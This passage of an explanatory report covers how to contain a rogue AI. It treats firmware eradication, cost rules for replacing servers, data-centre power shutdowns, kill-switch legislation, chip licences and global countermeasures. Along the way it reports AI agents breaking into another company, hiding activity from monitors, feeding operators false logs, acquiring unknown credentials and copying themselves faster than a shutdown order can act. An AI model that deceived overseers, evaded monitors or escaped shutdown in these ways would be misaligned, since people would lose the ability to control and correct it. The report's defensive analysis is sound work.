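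On 24 January 2012, EDA asked the department to disconnect its systems from the shared network. EDA's staff lost their email and websites, and its regional offices lost access to databases at headquarters. EDA's contractor found no significant threat and said simple repairs would solve the problem, according to CNNMoney (2013). The agency's chief information officer decided that only physical destruction would be completely safe.

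Lewis (2013), in *How Not to Handle a Malware Outbreak*, quotes the audit's list of what EDA destroyed, which includes desktops, printers, TVs, cameras, mice and keyboards. The agency destroyed more than $170,000 worth of equipment. By 1 August 2012 it had run out of money to continue, and it planned to destroy the rest, worth over $3 million, once it had the funds.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Malware Infections on EDA's Systems Were Overstated* (2013) reports no evidence of a widespread infection and no support for the decision to disconnect. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2013) describes common malware "originally found on two EDA computers" and puts the unnecessary spending at more than $2.7 million. Bangor Daily News' *How the Commerce Department spent almost $3 million on a cyberattack* (2013) counts six infected computers, but both counts are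 far below 146.

The destroyed equipment, including the keyboards people remember, was worth only about 6% of that bill. *US government agency overreacts to malware (Your tax dollars at work)* (TimW, 2013) reports that EDA spent $823,000 on the contractor's investigation, over $1 million on temporary systems and $688,000 on help with a long-term recovery plan. Destroying the equipment cost $4,300. The other agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, got rid of its malware within weeks. When the Commerce Department finally began restoring EDA's systems, it had nearly everything working again in just over five weeks.

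The chief information officer's fear had some basis. Auditors had been pointing out EDA's security weaknesses for years, and only months earlier Qihoo 360 had found Mebromi, which could survive a wiped disk. But the right response was to examine the infected computers, and EDA's own contractor had already done that. A company that has just removed a rogue AI could easily make the same error, because any machine might have compromised firmware, and that possibility can be used to justify destroying any amount of equipment.

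### The order of a sound eradication

Barracuda and the federal agencies with Cisco firewalls patched first and later learned that the intruders had stayed. EDA began destroying equipment while it was still mistaken about its infection. These cases, and the way a computer starts, suggest the following order of steps.

1. Disconnect the suspect devices from every network, including the management network, but leave them switched on if that is safe. An intruder who can still reach a device can change it while the defenders work, as the hackers did with Barracuda's gateways.
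2. Copy the evidence, starting with working memory, which a power cut erases, and then the disks, firmware and logs. This has to come before any cleaning because cleaning destroys evidence, and the defenders need it to learn what the intruder could reach.
3. Revoke every password, key and certificate that the devices held or that anyone typed into them. The evidence helps to show which ones these are. If a stolen credential still works when a clean machine goes back online, the intruder can simply log in to it.
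4. Rewrite the firmware from outside the machine, using images that came from the manufacturer through a computer the intruder never reached. The firmware runs before anything on the disk, so the defenders have to deal with it before they reinstall the disk.
5. Verify the result by reading the chips back and comparing them with the manufacturer's version, and by checking the server's attestation when it starts. A failed rewrite is much easier to put right now than after the server has a new operating system that the old firmware may have infected.
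6. Rebuild the operating system and programs from clean images. From backups, restore only data, and inspect any settings first, because Depthcharge could return through a backup.
7. Reconnect the machine and watch for the intruder's return, using monitoring that runs on other equipment. Before this point, an alarm could simply come from a foothold that nobody had removed yet. Now it means that something got past the earlier steps.

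Some credentials should be revoked before the third step. If an agent holds a key that controls the company's whole cloud account, somebody should revoke it within minutes and go through the rest after the evidence has been collected. They should use a computer that the intruder hasn't touched, or the intruder may get the new passwords too.

Leaving a machine switched on preserves the evidence in its memory, but if the machine is running the AI, it also keeps the model running. This is reasonable if the operators are sure that every connection is gone. If they aren't sure, they should cut the power, even though they will know less about what happened.

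In the fourth step, the UEFI firmware and the BMC firmware need to be rewritten together, because an intruder in the BMC can alter the UEFI firmware. Nobody should use a suspect BMC to install its own update, because the iLOBleed rootkit faked such updates.

For the sixth step, installing from a local drive avoids exposing servers that still have the network-boot flaw CVE-2026-97631.

When the intruder is an AI agent, a backup may contain the notes, task lists and logs that agents keep so they can continue after an interruption. If a company restores those files and starts the agent again, the agent may well resume what it was doing, even on clean hardware. Investigators should keep copies of the files as evidence, but the new system should start without them.

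How long to watch depends on the intruder, and no period is completely safe. The hackers at the federal agency waited nearly six months after their first break-in before using Firestarter to restore their other implant, so a month without alarms would have been little evidence that they were gone.

A company can't fully clean every machine, which is why Hugging Face rebuilt only the systems it doubted. Rewriting a server's chips from outside takes hours of skilled work, and some parts can't practically be rewritten that way. If a company doesn't trust those parts, it has to buy new ones.

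### Whether a replacement deserves more trust

A new server can be compromised before it arrives, while people are designing it, loading its firmware, packing it or shipping it.

Hardware is sometimes compromised by accident. *Security Risks and Modern Cyber Security Technologies for Corporate Networks* (Gharibi and Mirza, 2011) cites Dell's 2010 announcement that flash memory on some PowerEdge server motherboards contained malware, and treats it as a case of infected firmware. Dell, however, said that a known Windows worm had got into flash storage on a small number of boards, not into their firmware, and that complete new servers were unaffected. The infected boards were replacement parts, so the customers at risk were those repairing a server.

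Spies have also tampered with equipment on its way to customers. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA) from June 2010, which Edward Snowden had leaked. It describes how the agency diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, where staff installed implants, repacked the boxes and sent them on. This is strong evidence because the agency was describing its own work. The NSA chose particular targets, so the risk to an ordinary buyer was low, but a leading AI company would be a more likely target. Cisco responded by offering to ship equipment for some sensitive customers to unrelated addresses, which made it harder to tell whose it was.

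A replacement can also arrive with an accidental weakness. In July 2024, Binarly, the company that later bypassed Supermicro's firmware checks, disclosed a flaw it called PKfail. Hundreds of device models had shipped with test keys, some with "DO NOT TRUST" in their labels, at the top of their Secure Boot system. The private half of one key had leaked. Anyone who had it and enough control over a machine that trusted that key could make Secure Boot accept their own code. The affected firmware dated from 2012 to 2024.

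If a company replaces a server with another of the same model, it may get the same bad key. Installing a proper key would be better and costs far less. Some leaked keys are harder to replace. In 2023, extortionists published private keys from the computer maker MSI, including keys for Intel's Boot Guard. The chipset permanently stores a fingerprint of the Boot Guard key it trusts, so an update can't make existing boards reject that key if it is stolen.

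The best-known story of a hardware supply-chain attack has never been publicly confirmed. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in unusually firm terms. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them, and Supermicro said an outside investigation firm had found no malicious hardware on its boards. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

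Such an attack is technically possible, but in eight years no chip has been available to examine, so the story shouldn't much influence which servers to buy. The flaws Binarly demonstrated in the firmware checks on Supermicro boards are a better reason for caution, since Supermicro confirmed them by issuing fixes.

New hardware is still useful despite these problems. A rogue AI that has only been inside one company's network is very unlikely to have reached boards in a supplier's warehouse. It is more likely to have reached the systems the company uses to prepare new servers, which store firmware images and installation scripts. A company that sets up new machines using those systems may lose most of the benefit of buying them. It should download the firmware again, check each new server's chips before connecting it, and keep the results to compare with later checks.

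### When replacement is worth the money

Owners can decide between cleaning and replacing by comparing two amounts. Replace the device if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that an implant remains after cleaning, L is the loss to expect if one does, and C is the extra cost of replacing the device instead of cleaning it. The cost includes the time that the owner has to wait for a new one. Dividing C by L gives the break-even chance, above which replacement is the better choice.

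The figures below are invented for illustration. The loss for the ordinary server is the cost of another break-in on an office network, while the loss for the AI server is the cost of the theft of a valuable model or a second incident with the same agent.

| | Ordinary server | AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cleaning | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of replacing | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Extra cost of replacing (C) | $8,000 | $380,000 |
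| Loss if an implant remains (L) | $200,000 | $50 million |
| Chance that one remains (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Expected loss (p × L) | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Better choice | Clean | Replace |
| Break-even chance (C ÷ L) | 4% | 0.76% |

The AI server costs 40 times as much to replace, but its owner should tolerate less doubt about whether it is clean, because the possible loss is 250 times as large. The result depends on what the server does. If the same server ran only a public model and had no access to anything important, the loss might be $5 million. The break-even chance would then be 7.6%, and cleaning would be the better choice.

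Replacing the whole machine may not be the best choice even when the potential loss is $50 million. Suppose that the motherboard, which holds the UEFI firmware and the BMC, accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the 1% risk, and everything else, including the accelerators, accounts for 0.2. A new motherboard costs an extra $30,000 and avoids an expected loss of $400,000. Replacing the other parts costs another $350,000 but avoids only $100,000. The owner should replace the motherboard and clean the rest. In practice, nobody can divide the risk so precisely, but it is still worth considering the cheap parts separately from the expensive ones.

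The rule also assumes that the replacement is clean. If it has a 0.3% chance of carrying an implant, replacing the whole AI server reduces the risk by only 0.7 percentage points. That reduction is worth $350,000, less than the extra cost of replacement, so cleaning becomes the better choice. Checking new servers on arrival makes replacement more worthwhile.

Servers on the same network can't always be treated separately. If a company cleans 200 of them and each has an independent 1% chance of keeping an implant, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. Replacing half of them would reduce this only to about 63%. If a single implant is enough to let the intruder back into everything, replacing only some of the servers is poor value. The chances are probably not independent, since the same malware and cleaning method would tend to succeed or fail on all the servers together, but that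 is also a reason to make one decision for the whole group.

This rule made the decision easy for Barracuda's customers. The new gateway was free, so C was little more than the cost of installing it. If that was $1,000 and the possible loss was $200,000, replacement made sense whenever the chance of that loss was above 0.5%, and the hackers had already defeated one clean-up.

For EDA, the rule favors cleaning. The inspector general found only common malware, so a generous estimate of the chance that an implant would survive proper cleaning might be one in 10,000. At that estimate, destroying the remaining $3 million of equipment would have made sense only if the agency stood to lose at least $30 billion. But the rule wouldn't have helped the chief information officer, who believed that the infection was widespread and the attacker was a foreign state. Anyone can justify destruction by guessing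 a high enough value for p. The investigators should therefore estimate p, and put their reasons in writing, before anyone looks at the cost.

Very large losses cause a similar problem. If L is the end of civilisation, almost any p justifies replacing almost anything, so the rule is no use for choosing. It helps to count only the losses that replacement would prevent. Replacing a server doesn't remove a copy of the AI running on somebody else's machine or disable a password that still works. If those are the most likely ways for the AI to return, the money is better spent on finding copies and revoking credentials.

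After replacing a server, the owner can keep the old one unplugged in a locked room instead of destroying it. Investigators may want to examine it again when somebody publishes a new way to detect implants, as CISA did when it learned about Firestarter. Selling the server could pass an implant on to a buyer who doesn't know about the risk. Destruction makes most sense for drives that held the weights or other secrets, because the data itself is the danger and a drive costs little compared with the rest of the server.

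## What pulling the plug requires

Cleaning or replacing a server achieves little while the AI is still running on another, so somebody has to stop it first. If it runs on a single server, that means pulling the power cables. An AI that runs throughout a large building, or in several countries, is harder to stop because many people have to act, and some of them may not want to.

### Stopping a model in one building

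A data centre's power system exists to keep the servers on. Electricity comes in on the utility's line and passes through batteries to the racks. If the line fails, the batteries take over immediately. They usually last only minutes, but diesel generators start in that time and can run for as long as somebody refuels them.

Cutting the utility's line therefore doesn't stop the model. Somebody has to cut the power between the batteries and the servers, for example by opening the circuit breakers that feed the racks. Many server rooms also have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires and electrical accidents, which cuts power to the whole room.

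Who can pull the plug depends on who owns the equipment and the building. At a colocation data centre, the owner rents space and power to companies that bring their own servers. The company running the model can stop its software or switch off its servers remotely. The building's operator controls the breakers, batteries and generators, while the utility controls only the line outside. The model's developer may be a different company with no equipment in the building.

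Disconnecting the network instead of cutting the power preserves the evidence in memory, but it only works if somebody finds every connection. A large data centre often has fibre lines from several carriers as well as a separate management network, and the AI can stay connected through any one of them.

| Action | The model | Its outside connections | Weights on the drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model's software | Stops, if the software obeys | Other programs may stay connected | Remain |
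| Disconnect every network link | Keeps running | Gone | Remain |
| Cut the utility's line | Keeps running on backup power | Remain | Remain |
| Cut the power after the batteries | Stops | Gone | Remain |

None of these actions removes the weights, the agent's notes, the logs or any implant in the firmware.

Restoring the power can restart the model by accident. Many servers have a setting that turns them on when the power returns, and the software that manages large groups of servers often restarts whatever was running before a failure. After an emergency shutdown, the operator should leave the breakers open until somebody has removed or isolated the drives that hold the model's weights, then reconnect the racks one at a time.

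If the drives are encrypted and the owner holds the only keys, destroying the keys makes the weights on those drives unreadable within seconds. It does not affect a copy the AI saved elsewhere under a different key.

### Six steps, with the grid last

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, an October 2026 white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists cutting the electricity as the last of six steps. Colgan and colleagues put it last because it is the least precise and most costly. They also explain why each step might fail.

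| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI's activity | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has keys or accounts that no person knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on other people's machines |
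| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed path is enough to fail, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers outside the US |

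There is already some evidence about the first two steps. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Scribner, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

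Anthropic's figures are a reason not to rely on monitoring alone. In a test for its report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, the company ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitor ten times each. The monitor caught 8 every time and missed 20 every time.

For the second step, Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it on one request, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this can only be true of credentials that the product tracks. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

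The last step matters only when the earlier ones have failed. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to because the AI is acting autonomously. An intruder or the AI may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree in time that they have lost control.

These failures could easily happen together, because a capable AI could cause all of them. It might persuade or deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or send them false monitoring data so that nothing seems wrong. Colgan and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the last step would be needed only after an unlikely run of bad luck.

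According to the paper, people would most want to cut the power to a moderately dangerous AI on hardware they can identify. If an AI threatened civilisation, officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments it describes as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs. The original developer can't stop the agent, because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

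The example also shows that the grid is a crude tool, because the agent occupies only a few racks in a shared building and disconnecting the building would cut power to every other tenant. The operator could open the breakers for those racks alone. This fits the paper's conclusion that, when companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts and the grid is at best a weak backstop.

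### Why the servers may stay on

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the AI, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating the AI is difficult partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The places that could run a dangerous model are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

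The paper cites two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after they lost their grid connection. Virginia alone has had at least three such events since 2024.

On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia and caused a series of disturbances lasting milliseconds. As Data Center Dynamics reported in *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* (2025), 60 data centres using 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power at once. After several disturbances in quick succession, staff had to switch many sites back to the grid by hand, so the load stayed off the grid for hours.

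MishTalk (2026) puts the number that day at about 70 and describes a second event in February 2025, when another line failed and roughly 40 data centres did the same. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing Virginia's environment agency, reports that a substation fire in Loudoun County that summer left data centres on backup power for several days.

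Nobody was trying to stop the servers in any of these cases, but batteries and generators respond to a loss of power whatever its cause. If the authorities cut the grid supply and stopped fuel deliveries, they could limit how long the servers ran, but the servers might still run for days, which is a long time for a rogue AI.

Disconnecting many data centres at once can also endanger the power supply for everyone else. When this happened in July 2024, the grid operator PJM and the local utility had to reduce generation quickly to prevent a surge that could have caused blackouts. Mike Bryson of PJM told The Wall Street Journal, in *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026), that he worried about the same thing happening with 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. Officials who wanted to cut off a large cluster would therefore have to coordinate with the grid operator and probably do it in stages, which would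 take longer.

The US government can act quickly when electricity is short. During a winter storm in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised two grid operators and a utility to tell data centres to turn on their backup generators (Fortune, *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm*, 2026). The aim was to free up power for other customers while the data centres kept working, so a similar order would switch a data centre running a rogue AI to backup power without stopping the AI.

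Some future data centres may not use the grid at all, which would leave a utility with no line to cut. *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) reports that by October 2026 developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres, about 77 times the load that dropped off in July 2024. Many of these plants may never be built. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) describes doubts about whether large off-grid sites can work as advertised and justify their cost.

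### Who may give the order

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) mainly finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI fast enough. It explains that the people who wrote US electricity law did not anticipate that an industrial site might need to be disconnected urgently, or that activity inside one building could require an emergency response thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI could copy itself while they waited.

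Colgan and colleagues say current policy proposals don't solve this, because they address who should decide to stop an AI and not how to carry out the decision. That criticism applies only partly to the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress that would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and are offered to others by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

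The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain incidents, such as an AI interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or getting unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage would also count. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Government inspectors would then verify that the company had carried out the order.

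Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That maximum is about two weeks of the minimum revenue that brings a company under the bill. Vermeer worries that companies lack incentives to use a kill switch, and the penalty would help with that, though much less for the largest companies.

The mid-sized firm in the Brown example might well earn too little for the bill to apply. The developer that licensed the model would probably be covered, but it has no control over the adapted agent. The bill would therefore strengthen the second and third steps at the biggest companies and do little for the other steps.

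The bill would also require the company to preserve the model's weights after a shutdown order. This is sensible, since investigators need the evidence and the company might win its appeal. But the AI would remain intact in storage, and somebody would have to make sure it can't get out.

The bill was introduced in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to congressional records. Hall reports that it was still in committee on 15 September and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also raised the idea of mandatory kill switches that week.

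Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The bill is fairly clear about who would use it, but largely leaves the decision about when to the Secretary's judgement. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes much further, as its title suggests. A switch could do harm if an intruder got control of it, or if hospitals had come to depend on the model. The bill tells officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier model, which reduces the danger to hospitals but not the danger from intruders.

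Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, published on 14 September, that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. The title's objection is that superintelligent systems built in the US would overwhelm Britain anyway. That is a good reason to doubt that a British switch could control American companies, but a weaker reason against having a way to stop an AI in a British data centre, which an American order might not reach.

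### Whether the order comes in time

Colgan and colleagues add an important caveat in a footnote. Their analysis assumes an agent that can't quickly set itself up elsewhere, and they say that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If the agent can do this before people detect it and issue an order, pulling the plug is unlikely to work. The condition for success is roughly this:

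time to detect + time to decide + time to disconnect < time to copy and restart elsewhere

For a large model that has to take its weights with it, the size of the files sets a minimum for the right-hand side. The table uses the 605 GB version of Mistral Large 4 and assumes that an alarm goes off as soon as copying starts. It also assumes that a court order takes one day, which would be fast.

| Outgoing connection | Time to copy 605 GB | Pause after 30 minutes | Court order after one day |
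|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 13 hours | In time | Too late |
| 1 gigabit per second | 81 minutes | In time | Too late |
| 10 gigabits per second | 8 minutes | Too late | Too late |

A rule like OpenAI's could therefore work where a court could not, but only if the model's weights can't be copied out too quickly. A company can improve its chances by limiting how fast the servers that store the weights can send data out. The copy would also need accelerators to run on at its destination, which gives defenders a little more time to act.

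An agent that uses a model hosted by someone else can move much faster, because it only has to take its harness, notes and credentials. The model's host can still stop the agent by refusing its requests, provided the host knows which requests are the agent's.

An AI is harder to shut down when it runs at several sites. If it runs at 20 sites and each shutdown order has an independent 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that all 20 succeed is only about 36%.

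### Off-switches and expiring licences in chips

A switch inside the accelerator would avoid the need to find the right building and persuade its operator. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that run only with a valid "operating license", as Scribner reports. A typical scheme would work as follows:

1. A licensing authority signs a licence for a particular chip, using a private key that only the authority has. The licence covers a set period or amount of work.
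2. The chip checks the signature and records that it has used this licence.
3. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new one.

To shut down a rogue AI, the authority would stop issuing licences, because a chip without one stops running by default. Backup generators would not keep the chips running, and nobody would have to get a message through to a machine that the AI controlled.

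A chip with a 30-day licence might keep running for a month after the authority decided to stop it. Nitzberg's version, in which each chip needs a message every minute, would stop it almost at once. But a two-minute fault in the licensing system would also shut down every hospital and bank that relied on those chips.

Designers can put the licence check in the accelerator's firmware, which would let them add it to existing chips with an update. The check then depends on the same secure start-up that firmware implants attack, because an intruder who could load altered firmware could leave the check out. James Petrie, who published a firmware-based design in 2024, deals with this by requiring three security features:

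- **Firmware verification** makes the chip refuse firmware that its maker has not signed, so an intruder can't simply remove the check.
- **Rollback protection** makes it refuse older signed firmware, including versions from before the licence check existed. BlackX exploited a similar gap in Secure Boot.
- **Secure non-volatile memory** keeps the record of used licences through a power cut, so nobody can use the same licence twice.

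Public documents suggested to Petrie that NVIDIA's H100 already had all three. Petrie accepts that someone with physical access could still defeat the design, but thinks this might take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Physical attacks are a bigger concern for smuggled chips than for a rogue AI, which would need human help to carry one out.

An AI is more likely to get in through a flaw in properly signed firmware. Supermicro's boards also checked signatures, and Binarly repeatedly bypassed the checks. A stolen signing key would be just as bad. CNAS says that versions of the technology already exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were more optimistic, giving chip kill switches their top grade for readiness. Both views can be right if a basic switch is easy to build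 but hard to secure against a capable attacker.

Coverage is another limit. CNAS wants the countries with access to these chips to coordinate so that every leading AI chip has the mechanism. Until then, an AI could use chips without it, including those that people have already bought.

### If copies are already everywhere

The last resort is to act against computers worldwide at once. Vermeer (2025) examines three ways to do this in a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. The paper assumes that the AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic danger. It considers only what the US could conceivably do alone and at short notice, so it leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres.

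The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But a metal-clad building without windows reduces the field tenfold, and many large data centres may have comparable protection. Nobody can tell how much damage the pulse would do without trying it.

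Covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions, because each produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Other nuclear powers could mistake this for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the attack would wreck the power grids and communications that people need, while the AI might recover from backups. Vermeer thinks that the necessary conditions are extremely unlikely to all hold, and that cutting the power to specific sites would probably be better where defenders know which ones to target.

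The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks or the one that translates website names into numeric addresses, and physically disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables. Disrupting the name system looks the most manageable, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level are headquartered in the US. But local copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numeric addresses directly.

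Many companies outside the US help route internet traffic, and a complete physical shutdown is not feasible because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Shutting down the busiest of these would slow the AI, but it would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services. A complete shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove every copy and organise that work without the internet.

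The third option is to send other AI tools after the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete its copies. Both would have to break into computers and stay there, much like malware. A hunter with tight limits might be too weak to win, while one with more freedom might become a second rogue AI. A kill switch in the vermin would help people remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might use it to defeat them.

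The hunters' one advantage would be computing power, since they could use entire data centres while a rogue AI might have to rely on hacked machines. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws since the paper came out in November 2025, which would help both sides.

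Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. If governments had agreed on plans beforehand, they could combine many local and national responses instead of using one drastic global one. Preventing the situation matters even more, because there may be no good way out of it.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan before the crisis.

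They also disagreed sharply about what to do, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of the responses were incompatible. A plan for pulling the plug therefore needs a quick way to find out whose AI it is. Hugging Face had no quick way to do this in July 2026.
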